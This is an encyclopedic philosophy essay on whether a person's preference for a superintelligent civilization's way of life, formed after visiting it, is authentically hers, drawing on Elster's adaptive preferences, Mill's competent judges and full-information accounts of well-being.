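# Authenticity of Preferences Changed by Exposure to a Superior Way of Life

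## What the question is and why it is hard

The authenticity of changed preferences is a problem in moral and political philosophy. Suppose a person sees another way of life and comes to want it, but would never have wanted it otherwise. On one view, she has learned something about what is worth wanting. On another, whoever showed it to her has altered her. Emigrants and converts have long faced this problem, and superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could raise it in a new setting. Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes twelve ways the future might go. In one of them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, humans, cyborgs, uploads (minds that run on computers) and superintelligences coexist peacefully because of property rights.

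The *human domain* is the territory that humans govern for themselves, and the *neighbour* is the superintelligent civilization across its border. *Exposure* is seeing, hearing about or sampling the neighbour's way of life, without force or threat. "Superior" means only that the people who come to want that way of life think it is better, and they may be wrong.

Now take one case. Mara lives in the human domain and is content there. She does research on a crop blight, sits on her town's council and has her parents two streets away. One summer she spends a month with the neighbour. Nobody lies to her and nobody forces her to do anything. She comes home wanting to join. Suppose it were possible to put a number on how good a year of each life is by her own lights, before the visit and after it:

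| | A year of staying | A year of joining |
|---|---|---|
| By Mara's preferences before the visit | 6 | 2 |
| By the preferences she has after it | 3 | 9 |

The numbers are only illustrative. Before the visit, staying scores 4 higher than joining, and afterwards joining scores 6 higher than staying. We need a further assumption to conclude that the visit did her good because 9 is more than 6. Each row records how one set of preferences ranks the two lives. Multiplying every number in the top row by ten would not change that ranking, so comparing numbers between rows requires a common unit, which the rows do not provide.

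The earlier and later Mara also disagree about whether she should have gone. If the earlier Mara had known how the trip would end, she would have seen it as swapping a 6 for a 2 and stayed at home. The later Mara thinks staying at home would have left her with a 3 when she could have had a 9. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* contrasts decisions of this sort, such as whether to emigrate, with deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk, where the person who gets wet minds the rain about as much as the person who left the umbrella behind. With emigration, the usual strategies for choosing give no immediate guidance. Governments and whole societies face the same difficulty. If the neighbour has interfered with Mara, it ought perhaps to keep its distance, and the human domain may have grounds for closing the border, but if she has learned something, a closed border keeps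 people content by keeping them ignorant.

### Preference, authenticity, autonomy and interference

A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another that guides what a person chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. "Subjective" means that it belongs to somebody, so "Mara prefers home" is a different claim from "home is better". Some economists use the word only for a pattern in what people choose. On that usage there is little to discuss, since Mara chose one thing in spring and another in autumn. The question arises only if preferences are states of mind, which can have a history and can belong to a person more or less fully.

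An *authentic* preference is one that counts as the person's own, and accounts differ on what that takes. Authenticity is one half of *autonomy*, which means governing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person to act are independent and authentic. A prisoner who longs to get out is unfree, though the longing may be entirely his own. Mara's position is nearly the reverse, since she is free to stay or go but it is unclear whether her preference is her own.

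Theories of autonomy usually require authenticity and competence, which means rational thought, self-control, and freedom from debilitating mental illness and systematic self-deception. Suppose that Mara is competent both before and after her preference changes. Then if anything is wrong with her new preference, it is a lack of authenticity. But a test of authenticity can't disqualify every want with an outside cause, because nearly everyone would fail it, and any plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out.

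*Interference* is conduct by one party that wrongly intrudes on another's self-government. The political philosopher Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, lists the ways to hinder a choice. Someone can remove an option, replace it with a worse one by attaching a penalty, or misrepresent it through deception or manipulation. An offer that a person can refuse does none of these, since it adds an option and leaves the old ones in place. Interference as defined here is always wrongful, whereas a hindrance in Pettit's sense reduces freedom even when it is justified, and even when the person welcomes it. The larger difference is that his list is about options. By the terms of the case, the neighbour did nothing to Mara's options except perhaps add to them. People worry instead about her wants, and much of the dispute between the two sides is over whether someone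 can interfere with a person by changing her wants while leaving every option in place.

### What a visit can do to a person

Exposure can correct a person's beliefs, give her a new option, or change what she cares about. Any of these might lead Mara to want to join.

Take beliefs. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities will stop buying it if she stops thinking so, and nobody would suppose that her deeper wants had moved. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a simple model of such changes in 1977, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences sets out. Let U(X) be the value a person puts on an option X, averaged over all the ways things might turn out and weighted by how likely she thinks each of them. When she learns that some proposition A is true, her new value for X is

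U_A(X) = U(A ∩ X)

which is to say, the value she *already* gave to X and A together. Put Mara into this. Let A be the proposition that people who join the neighbour keep their friends and find work worth doing. Suppose she always thought joining would be worth 9 if A were true and 0 if it were false, and gave A two chances in nine. Then joining was worth 2/9 × 9 + 7/9 × 0 = 2 to her before the trip. She goes, sees that A is true, and joining is worth 9. Staying can fall in the same way. She finds out that the neighbour cured her crop blight years ago, and a year of working on it at home, which she had put at 6, is worth 3. Every number in the table has come out right, and Mara cares about exactly what she cared about before.

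Adding an option, by contrast, does not by itself change Mara's ranking. She may have learned only on the visit that the neighbour takes newcomers. If she rates staying at 6 and joining at 2, she still stays. Pettit says we ordinarily assume that a significantly different option adds to our freedom, whether or not anyone takes it up.

Mara's month away also changes what she cares about. Suppose she had all her facts right before she left, including those about the cure, the friends and the work. The month still halves the weight she gives to her parents, the council and the rest of what home offers, so that staying drops from 6 to 3, and it makes the neighbour's kind of life matter to her four and a half times as much as it did. No fact would have brought the earlier Mara to agree with the later one. Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, complain that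 standard rational choice theory misses changes that come from experience, because it holds a person's fundamental preferences fixed and treats every change in what she chooses as the effect of new information.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in information, prices and income, can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. If that were always true, the only question would be whether Mara got her facts right. But a stable-preference explanation can fit someone's behaviour without being true of her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, models in which only beliefs change work only under fairly strong constraints, and it is hard to make sense of refining one's taste or restraining oneself on such models.

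Only a change in what Mara cares about raises the authenticity question directly. When a new want follows from a corrected belief, it is based on her older wants, so it is hers if they were. She could still complain that the information was false or one-sided, but that would be a complaint about honesty. A new option doesn't change how she ranks her options. When what she cares about changes, however, her older wants don't support the new one. She would have rejected it before the visit and approves of it only afterward, so it makes sense to ask whose want it is.

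In practice the effects are very hard to tell apart. The table fits whether Mara only learned or only changed, and an onlooker who knows just that she was happy in spring and packing in autumn cannot say which happened. Often one event has both effects. When Mara meets a 130-year-old woman who is learning the cello, she learns a fact about medicine that she could add to a list of pros and cons. The meeting may also permanently change how she sees her life at home, apart from anything the fact gives her reason to conclude.

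Asking Mara beforehand would help less than one might hope. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticise AI researchers for treating human preferences as fixed targets, and they collect a good deal of evidence against doing so from psychology and economics. People often form a preference only when someone asks for it. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. On this view, asking about a preference already influences it. Mara's 2 for joining may not have existed before someone asked her, since she had little reason to hold a firm view of a life she had never seen. If so, the visit formed a preference more than it changed one.

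Her preferences would also have changed if she had stayed at home. Kanwal and Tran also review findings that what people care about shifts with age, circumstances and their own past choices. The fair comparison is therefore with a *baseline*, the course her preferences would have taken without the visit, which nobody observes. Ten more years of council meetings might have caused some of the fall from 6 to 3 anyway.

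Even correcting someone's beliefs may involve manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses the worry that someone can manipulate others with entirely accurate information by choosing which facts to present. This worry applies to a month-long tour of another way of life, even if everything the visitor learns is true, because someone chose what to show them.

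### The two arguments

The case that the neighbour has interfered with Mara goes like this.

1. Her want to join would not exist but for the neighbour.
2. A want is a person's own only if it formed in the right way.
3. Mara could not foresee how the visit would change her, so in agreeing to the visit she did not agree to the change.
4. Changing someone's wants in this way intrudes on her self-government, even without force.
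5. Therefore the neighbour interfered with Mara, and her want to join is not properly her own.

Premise 1 is only about causes, and Mara's parents caused her love of home in much the same sense. The next two premises are needed to show what is special about this cause. Premise 2 comes from philosophers such as John Christman and Alfred Mele, who hold that a person's autonomy depends partly on how she came to be as she is. Premise 3 draws on the idea of a transformative experience, which teaches a person something she could not otherwise know and changes what she cares about most. To reach the conclusion, a defender must also hold that a process a person could not foresee is not "the right way", which the premises do not quite state.

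Support for premise 4 comes from the study of manipulation, which philosophers usually distinguish from both coercion and rational persuasion. Examples include nagging someone and making her feel guilty for what she prefers. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith counted advertising as manipulation too, and in 1958 compared its target to a man beset by demons who give him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. Nobody forces the man to buy a shirt, so if Galbraith was right that something has still gone wrong, force is not the only way to intrude on a person.

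The case that Mara has learned something runs as follows.

1. What she saw gave her reasons to want to join.
2. A person who changes her mind in response to reasons is governing herself, and nobody is interfering with her.
3. Her earlier contentment rested on not knowing how people live across the border.
4. Therefore her want to join is her own, and her earlier ranking has no special claim to overrule it.

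Whether premise 1 is plausible depends on what kind of reasons it means. If the visit gave Mara reasons to *believe* things, the premise is easy to accept, but it covers only the part of the change that came from new beliefs. To cover the rest, the visit must also have given her reasons to *care* differently, which is contentious. David Hume held that reason alone can never move the will. His followers conclude that a want can be mistaken only if it is inconsistent with other wants or depends on a false belief. On their view, there was nothing for Mara to learn about what ultimately to care about. Their opponents reply that some preferences are a kind of belief, so reasons can count for or against them as they do for other beliefs. Premise 2 draws on accounts like Bernard Berofsky's, which treat autonomy as a general capacity to respond to reasons, whatever the history of a particular want.

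Premise 3 relies on the idea of an adaptive preference, one that a person has adjusted, usually without noticing, to fit what is available. The doubt that the first argument raises about the later Mara's preferences therefore applies to the earlier Mara's too. If a want needs the right kind of history to count as hers, then so does her earlier contentment, which formed in a place where she had nothing to compare it with.

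## Adaptive preferences and contentment before contact

In the fable, a fox wants some grapes, can't reach them, decides they are sour and goes away satisfied. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), the political theorist Jon Elster used the fox as his model of an adaptive preference to challenge utilitarians, who judge an arrangement by how far it gives people what they want. If somebody fences off the vineyard, a utilitarian seems bound to say that the fox loses nothing, because it thinks the grapes are sour. But the fox thinks so only because it can't have them, so its opinion is a poor justification for the fence. A government that defended a closed border by pointing out how few citizens want to leave would have an equally poor justification if those citizens wanted to stay only because they couldn't leave.

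### How the fox changes its mind

Wanting many things that one can't have is hard to live with. Sometimes the strain goes away because the person's desire for what is out of reach weakens by itself. Elster calls this mechanism a drive that works behind the person's back. An earlier version of his chapter, in Sen and Williams's (1982) edited collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, gives more detail about what does and doesn't count as an adaptive preference.

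Deliberate character planning doesn't count as adaptive preference formation. A Stoic or a Buddhist who understands why she is frustrated may set out to change her wants so that she can satisfy more of them, acting on a want about her own wants. The result can look much like the fox's rejection of the grapes he can't reach, although Elster thinks some signs help distinguish the two. An unconscious drive to reduce frustration tends to overshoot, making people meeker than their situation requires. It also tends to make them devalue what is out of reach, whereas a planner tries to value what she has more highly. A man in a disappointing marriage, for example, can dwell on the faults of the women who refused him or learn to appreciate his wife's good points. In general, though, only the process that formed a want can settle which kind it is, and direct evidence of that process is usually unavailable.

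If Mara spent her twenties wishing for the neighbour's life, saw that she would never have it and set herself to love her town, she planned her contentment. If the wish just faded, her contentment is adaptive. If she never had the wish, it isn't clear that the fable fits her, since the fox began by wanting the grapes.

Wishful thinking also differs from adaptive preference, because it changes how a person sees her situation but not what she values. A man who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, or he may decide that the top job isn't worth having, and only the second is an adaptive preference. People in the human domain might falsely believe that the neighbour's newcomers are miserable, or they might know that the newcomers are thriving and still not want to live like that. A truthful visit would correct the false belief but might not change the lack of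 interest.

Contentment of this kind is convenient for rulers, but Elster mostly rejects the suspicion that they arrange it. He agrees with the historian Paul Veyne that rulers can't simply set out to produce such attitudes, and he explains the contentment by its benefit to the subjects, who would find constant frustration unbearable. So a government in the human domain could benefit from its citizens' low expectations without having caused them. If it did cause them, say by censoring news from across the border, that would be manipulation, which Elster treats separately.

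### Shrinking the options and widening them

According to Elster, adaptation also differs from learning because it is reversible. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum illustrates his contrast with people who prefer the city while they live in the city and the country while they live in the country. What people learn from experience tends to stay learned. This suggests testing a changed preference by taking the new options away and seeing whether the preference lasts.

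Suppose the neighbour stops taking newcomers a year after Mara's visit. If five years later she again rates staying at 6 and joining at 2, her desire to join rose when she could join and fell when she no longer could, as an adaptive preference would. If she still rates joining at 9, she seems to have learned something.

But if Mara's want persists after contact ends, that doesn't prove she learned anything from the neighbour. A heavy smoker still wants cigarettes where nobody sells them, though cigarettes taught him nothing about what is worth wanting. A month with the neighbour might leave Mara with a similar craving, or only with habits she can't shake off, such as expecting every day to go smoothly. The want's fading would be ambiguous too. Once the border closes, Mara, like the fox, wants something out of reach, and wanting it hurts. Sour grapes could then wear away a want she had good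 reason to have. In that case, her later contentment would be the adaptive preference, and the want to join would be what she had learned.

Elster also considers what happens when options widen. People whose wants had shrunk to fit their old options may simply readapt to the new ones, or they may stop adapting altogether, as shown by the best thing they can think of now lying beyond even the wider options. He suggests this second response as one explanation for the well-known finding that American soldiers were more frustrated over promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were good. The sociologist Robert Merton had attributed the frustration to excessive hopes. Elster suggests instead that soldiers stop suppressing the wish for promotion once promotions become frequent and follow general rules.

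Elster's main example is whether the Industrial Revolution left people better off in 1850 than in 1750. As Brian Barry explained the argument in his 1983 review of the book for the London Review of Books, people's own preferences may not settle the question, because a majority in 1750 might prefer life in 1750 and a majority in 1850 might prefer life in 1850. This is the same pattern as in Mara's table, but for a whole society. Counting unsatisfied wants could even make 1850 look worse, because industry widened what people could have and their wants then grew faster than their options. Elster responds by giving autonomy its own weight. Frustrated wants are some evidence that people no longer limit their wants to what they can get, so the more frustrated society may be the better one.

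Barry objected that hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850, so it is unclear who would compare them. Someone in 1850 might well say that a hard life in 1750 would have been all right if he had grown up in it. Barry also asked why a utilitarian should count unsatisfied wants. If we count satisfied wants instead, a society with more of both kinds comes out ahead, and we don't need autonomy to explain why. Mara's case avoids the first problem because she has been in both places, though she has had only a month in one of them.

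On Elster's standard, Mara would show signs of release if, after the visit, she most wanted something neither side could give her, such as the neighbour's way of life with her parents still two streets away. If she instead came home wanting exactly what the neighbour offers, her wants would fit her new options as neatly as they had fitted her old ones, which should make us a little suspicious of both sets of wants.

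Elster tentatively adds a formal condition for autonomous preferences. Write x P₁ y to mean that a person strictly prefers x to y when she has one set of options, and use P₂ for her preferences when she has another. Then there should be no x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

Jon Elster holds that when a person's options change, a preference between two of them may become indifference, or indifference a preference, but the ranking should not reverse. In one of his examples, a labourer moves to the city and comes to favour the mechanised kinds of farming that he used to rank lowest. No kind of farming is open to him any longer, so the move gave him no reason to rerank them.

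If Mara's ranking of staying and joining reversed only because she gained a new option, she violates this condition. At least one of her rankings is then suspect, but the condition doesn't show which. A more helpful test of Elster's is that if a person wants to do something, is free to do it, is free not to do it, and knows all this, then necessity can't have shaped her want. Mara passes this test after the visit because she knows she may join or stay. If she didn't know before the visit that the neighbour took newcomers, she failed it then, so her earlier contentment is the suspect preference.

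This doesn't completely clear the later want. Elster allows that a want that passes may still come from some other disreputable mechanism, and one he mentions could easily be Mara's. People with *counteradaptive* preferences want things because they don't have them. If Mara joined the neighbour and within a year longed to return to a life of crop blight and council meetings, a counteradaptive preference would be the natural explanation.

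### What is wrong with adapting

Even if Mara's contentment was adaptive, it isn't clear that this counts against it. Barry observed in the London Review of Books that most of us acquire a taste for what we can get and lose it for what we can't, and he asked why we shouldn't. Elster seems to object that the process is purely causal, but he concedes that every desire has causes. Barry thought the fox was irrational because it deluded itself about the grapes, but someone in 1850 who cared more for knick-knacks and less for poaching than people had in 1750 need not have been deluded about anything.

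Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy and tries to explain why. He says that it works through *covert influence*. An influence is covert when the person is necessarily unaware that it explains her preference. "Necessarily" matters because people don't know what causes most of their tastes, and this does no harm. But if the fox said to itself "I am calling these grapes sour because I can't reach them", it could hardly go on thinking them sour. A preference that depends on such an influence isn't one that the person has decided on for herself. This also explains why character planning is different, since a planner knows what she is doing and why.

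Colburn notes a complication: someone might openly decide to change and then go to an expert who uses covert methods. If Mara had asked the neighbour to make her love its way of life by whatever means worked best, there might be a stronger case for calling her new want her own than if the same change had happened on an ordinary holiday.

Covert influence could lie behind either of Mara's rankings. She may be content in spring because she has never had an alternative, and she may want to join in autumn because her hosts chose the best month of the year and the most charming guides. On Colburn's account, the test is whether she could understand the explanation for her preference and still keep it. This is fairer than asking which preference had outside causes, since both did, but it is demanding for a visitor to a superintelligent civilization, who may not be able to follow a full account of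 how the visit influenced her.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum focus less on the process than on what people go without. In their introduction, Sen and Williams argue that something can be valuable to a person who doesn't desire it. Under a severely oppressive regime, she may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience to think of it. Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme came to their village, they had apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were much more discontented. They petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they would not have chosen to go back to their old life. Another woman, Jayamma, carried heavier loads than the men at a brick kiln for less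 pay, and didn't complain because she saw that as the way things were.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats sour grapes as one type of adaptation. In the wider sense, people have adapted when they feel better about their lives than their circumstances warrant. Applying this definition requires some view of what circumstances warrant, and Nussbaum thinks Elster needs one too. Children may want to fly like birds, and they are probably better off when they later give up the idea. Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. These wishes shrank to fit what was possible, much as the fox's did, and nobody objects to that. She thinks the discontent of the Industrial Revolution was worth having because people had begun to want things that human beings have a right to.

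This makes Mara, as she was in the spring, look much less like a victim. She had enough to eat, useful work, a say in how her town was run and her family close by. Unless lacking anything the neighbour has counts as deprivation, she wasn't deprived, so her contentment wasn't hiding deprivation.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner goes further in defence of adaptation, arguing that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He points out that our preferences in general are sensitive to past choices, which supports a presumption in their favour. On his view, an adaptive preference is acceptable if the person endorses it on reflection. He admits that it is difficult to say how much reflection this takes. People can reflect and still endorse something irrational, but if we required full information about every alternative, hardly anyone would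 qualify. The trouble for Mara is that both her rankings may pass this test, since in spring she could endorse staying as sincerely as she could endorse joining in autumn.

### Contentment with ageing and death

Nearly all humans expect to grow old and die, and many have made some sort of peace with it. No one has ever been able to avoid either, so sour grapes probably played some part in how people came to feel about them. Some of what people say also looks like Elster's overshooting. For example, a man of seventy-five who dreads his next birthday may still insist that he would turn down twenty more healthy years if someone offered them free.

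If acceptance of death is adaptive, the argument that the neighbour interfered with Mara is weaker. That argument began from the claim that she would not want to join without the neighbour's influence. Perhaps she had always wanted a longer life, but suppressed the want because there was no use in having it. Meeting the 130-year-old cellist would then have removed her reason for suppressing the want without creating it.

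Nussbaum observes that we get used to having the bodies we have, which is a reason for caution. Bodies age, and getting used to that may be as sensible as giving up the wish to fly. By her standard, we would have to ask whether people have a right to longer lives than they now get. Her list of central capabilities includes being able to live a life of normal length, but what counts as normal depends on which side of the border we look at.

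In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* to detect *status quo bias*, a preference for the way things are just because they are that way. Their main example was whether it would be good to raise human intelligence. In the test, we take someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad and ask her whether lowering it would be bad too. If she says yes, she thinks the present level is about the best possible, and she owes us an explanation of why. If she can't give one, we have reason to suspect bias.

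We can run the test on length of life. Suppose that people in the human domain live to about 80, and that Mara's council thinks it would be bad if they lived to 110, but nobody on the council thinks it would be good if they lived to 50. The council then needs to explain why 80 is the right number, since it resulted from human evolution and the state of medicine, neither of which is a process for finding the best length for a life.

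Bostrom and Ord also have a *double reversal test*, which can be adapted to this case. Suppose a pollutant gets into the water and threatens to take thirty years off everyone's life. The council approves a permanent treatment that adds thirty years, so people still live to 80. Later the pollutant clears, and everyone can now expect to reach 110. If the council wouldn't put the pollutant back, it is hard to see how it can think that 110 is worse than 80.

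Still, some people can meet the challenge. They might say that young people need the old to give up their posts, or that a society which has organised its pensions, marriages and elections around lives of 80 years would find it very disruptive to reorganise them. The double reversal test weakens the second answer, since the change has already happened by the end of the test, but it doesn't weaken the first. Both tests also concern what people judge to be good. Someone could fail them through habit or lack of imagination without having felt the fox's frustration, so failing is at most indirect evidence that her acceptance of death is adaptive.

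The more serious worry is that one could debunk almost any contentment in this way, by finding something a person can't have and calling her happiness without it adaptive. Most people, for example, are content without being able to fly. The neighbour's citizens are presumably content without whatever a still more advanced civilization would have. If their contentment is as suspect as Mara's was, her new contentment among them would be suspect too.

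Elster's account doesn't go that far. Contentment is adaptive only if the drive produced it, and someone who never felt the lack of a thing needed no drive to stop her feeling it. We can also get some evidence about whether contentment is adaptive. Suppose a thousand people visit the neighbour, learn that they could live to 200, and are free to join, but 300 of them come home for good. Nobody can now say that those 300 are content because the neighbour's way of life is out of reach. A critic may say that habit or fear is holding them back, but he should then tell us what result would have changed his mind. The other 700 are harder to interpret. Some may have lost an adaptive preference, while others learned a fact or picked up a new taste. Showing that someone's contentment was adaptive removes a reason to trust her old preference, but doesn't by itself give us a reason to trust her new one.

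### Whether welcomed steps can lead in a circle

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses the term "adaptive preferences" quite differently. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he uses it for a kind of conservatism. People tend to resist changes to their current situation, but once a change has happened, they get used to it and resist changes to the new situation. This need not involve frustration or self-deception, and it applies as much to people who have everything they want as to people who have very little.

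Von Weizsäcker is trying to rescue economists' practice of judging an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the economy also shapes those preferences, this is like measuring with a rod whose length depends on the object being measured. The two rows of Mara's table, which share no common unit, are an example. But von Weizsäcker says that if we knew how the rod changed, we might still be able to measure with it.

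Von Weizsäcker proposes looking at sequences of improvements, in which the person welcomes each step by the preferences she has when she takes it. Such a sequence might end where it began. She could then repeat it indefinitely without ever becoming better off, and a clever enough guide could charge her for each cycle. Von Weizsäcker proves that this can't happen if preferences are adaptive in his sense and also satisfy conditions he calls continuity (roughly, preferences don't jump), non-satiation (roughly, people always want more of something) and regularity (a further technical requirement).

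An example with only two options shows why adaptation does not lead people in a circle. Suppose that Mara, while living at home, would rather live in a border town. She moves and gets used to it. Getting used to a place makes people favour it more, so she still prefers the border town to home and does not complete the circle by moving back.

With three options, conservatism alone isn't enough. Imagine that Mara's preferences depend on where she lives in this way:

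| Where she lives | Her ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Home | Border town, home, neighbour |
| Border town | Neighbour, border town, home |
| With the neighbour | Home, neighbour, border town |

Whenever she prefers another place to the one she is in, she still prefers it after moving there, as the conservative rule requires. Yet she will move from home to the border town, then to the neighbour, then back home, and welcome every move. This example does not refute the theorem, because the theorem's further conditions suit goods that people can have in any quantity, such as food or hours of medical care. The theorem applies more naturally to a border that lets in a little of the neighbour's way of life each year than to one big decision about whether to emigrate.

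Von Weizsäcker also proves a result in the other direction. If no sequence of improvements is circular, and if what people end up choosing on a given budget doesn't depend on their initial preferences, then there is a function V that behaves rather like a fixed scale of value. V(y) is greater than V(x) when a person can get from x to y by steps they welcome, so a circle of such steps would require V(x) to be greater than itself.

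However, a higher V means only that a series of welcomed steps leads there. Someone at the start might still be appalled by the destination. This does not trouble von Weizsäcker. He praises entrepreneurs who carry out projects that most citizens would have rejected beforehand but approve of afterwards, and he thinks a society that put every such project to a vote would stagnate. He does accept that where people end up may depend on where they began, in which case they can settle on something better than anything close to it but not the best they could have had.

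He also relies on what he calls the Improvement Axiom, which holds that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even when they know that their preferences will change along the way. Mara welcomed each step as it came, first the month's visit and then the chance to join. But if she had known in spring where the visit would lead, she would have stayed at home, so the axiom is false of the earlier Mara.

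## Whether someone who has lived both ways is the better judge

Mara in autumn has an advantage over Mara in spring because she has seen both ways of life. The classic argument that this should count comes from John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill held that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable as ends, which critics called a doctrine worthy of pigs. He replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. In his view, the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both clearly prefer, and not because they feel they ought to. If they would put up with more discontent to keep it, and wouldn't trade it for any amount of the other, it is so much better in quality that quantity hardly matters. According to *Higher and Lower Pleasures* (Gibbs, 1986), Mill thought that only experienced and competent judges can measure quantity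 too, so we can't check their verdict against a separate measure of pleasure.

Applied to Mara, the argument goes like this.

1. Of two ways of life, the better is the one preferred by people acquainted with both.
2. In spring Mara was acquainted only with home, and by autumn she was acquainted with both.
3. In autumn she prefers the neighbour's way of life.
4. Therefore her later preference outranks her earlier one.

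Premise 1 goes a little beyond Mill, who mostly compares pleasures, though he does say that people acquainted with both prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties. A bigger problem is that Mara is only one judge. Of the thousand visitors imagined earlier, 700 joined and 300 came home for good. That is a clear majority, but Mill's test requires "almost all", so it doesn't settle which way of life is better.

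Mill also requires his judges to be equally capable of appreciating and enjoying both options. If the month with the neighbour dulled Mara's enjoyment of council meetings, it introduced her to the second way of life but also took away her competence to judge the first.

Mill's own examples don't clearly favour the later Mara either. He says no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool is more satisfied with his life. Presumably few people who refuse have ever been fools. They refuse because of what they value now, and Mara in spring could refuse the neighbour's offer for the same reason, however satisfied she would be afterwards. The neighbour's citizens could answer that their way of life is better than hers, just as hers is better than the fool's.

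### What a fully informed Mara would want

Later philosophers replaced Mill's panel of judges with an imaginary, better-informed version of the person herself. On a *full-information account*, what is good for Mara is what she would want if she knew, and had vividly grasped or experienced, what each of her options would be like. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the idea to Mill's test. In Henry Sidgwick's early version, from 1874, the person has a perfect forecast of each outcome, "emotional as well as intellectual". Richard Brandt in 1979 and Peter Railton in 1986 worked out modern versions.

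*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) shows how philosophers revised the full-information theory of well-being to meet objections. In the simplest version, something is good for me if I want it. But I might want a strong drug because I don't know its long-term effects, so the theory must require information. Information about two films won't tell me how each would affect me, so the theory must also require experience. The resulting version relies on the desires of someone who has experienced every life open to me, understands all of it and makes no mistakes about how to get what she wants.

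What that person wants for herself may be of little use to me. If I'm an uneducated labourer and my informed self has learned to love proving theorems, her wish for a hard mathematical problem has little bearing on what would be good for me. Railton therefore treats the informed self as an adviser. A person's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid knowledge and reasoned without error. For Mara, the adviser would be a version of her who knows both lives thoroughly and says what the Mara of spring should want.

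Correcting a person's preferences seems odd if those preferences are what make things good for her. The philosopher David Enoch made this point in 2005 with the example of a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would be right even with a flat battery. Sobel replies that an informed person still has something to get right, namely what each option would really be like. A want based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a want for that thing. If Mara imagined in spring that the neighbour's newcomers were lonely and idle, her score of 2 was for a life that nobody across the border leads.

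This is a good reason to listen to the later Mara, but only where the month gave her a more accurate understanding of the neighbour's life. It doesn't support the part of her new ranking that comes from a change in what she cares about.

### Why no single judge may be able to weigh both lives

Connie Rosati criticized full-information accounts in a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. One of her objections is that what is good for a person has to connect with what that person cares about, and someone may not care what her ideal adviser thinks. For example, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of herself would like her to.

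Shemmer gives an example closer to Mara's case. Suppose my informed self goes through a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. He now thinks I should convert too. Converting could still be unreasonable from where I stand, even if I know that he wants me to. Shemmer proposes that an adviser should give only advice that could in principle be justified to the actual person, if necessary through someone she has good reason to trust. Otherwise the advice is an imposition. If knowing everything about the neighbour would permit Mara to join without requiring her to, her informed self may be in the same position as the convert.

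Rosati's other objection is that the ideal adviser may be impossible. Comparing ice creams is fairly easy. Sobel describes how a careful tester would cleanse the palate between flavours, make sure people were equally hungry for each one and vary the order. Eating licorice ice cream leaves a person with the same tastes as eating peach would. But someone deciding whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or stay firmly oblivious to them is also deciding whether to develop or stifle certain sensibilities. Among normal people, only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life. An adviser who could appreciate both, Rosati argues, would be such a chameleon that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

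Norlin thought that trying to imagine the adviser leads to vexing problems, but he wasn't convinced that she is impossible. He also thought Rosati might accept a more modest account, in which the adviser knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. That would help with Mara's factual mistakes, but it would not help her find a neutral position from which to weigh her parents and the council against the neighbour's way of life, because the visit changed how much those things matter to her.

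The order of experiences raises a related difficulty. Sobel points out that nobody can sample all her possible first kisses, because after many kisses she can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. Mara likewise can't return to the life she scored at 6, which was life at home as someone who had never seen the neighbour.

With many visitors, we could vary the order as the ice cream tester does. Suppose 100 people raised in the human domain spend a month with the neighbour, and 80 come to prefer life there. Another 100 people, raised by the neighbour, spend a month in the human domain. If 80 of this second group come to prefer the human domain, people may just like whatever is new to them. If 80 still prefer life with the neighbour, novelty can't explain both results. A critic could still say that the first group liked the novelty and the second preferred what they were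 used to. Medical researchers who give the same patients two drugs in turn can wait for the first drug to wear off, but we can't do the same with the effects of an upbringing.

### Living each life and forgetting it

Philosophers have imagined a way to remove the effect of living one life before the other. Mara lives at home for forty years, then forgets those years completely. She then lives with the neighbour for forty years, unaware that she has ever lived anywhere else. Finally, all her memories return and she compares the two lives. The order shouldn't matter, because neither life has coloured her experience of the other.

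Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that even this would fail. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013) sets out his objections. Remembering a life is different from living it, especially for someone whose outlook has changed greatly. While Mara was living at home, a good harvest or a dinner with her parents may have been the best thing that happened all month. When she remembers it alongside forty years with the neighbour, it may seem small. The woman who remembers both lives has a third outlook, different from those of the women who lived them. We could add a row for her to Mara's table, but nothing makes that row the correct one.

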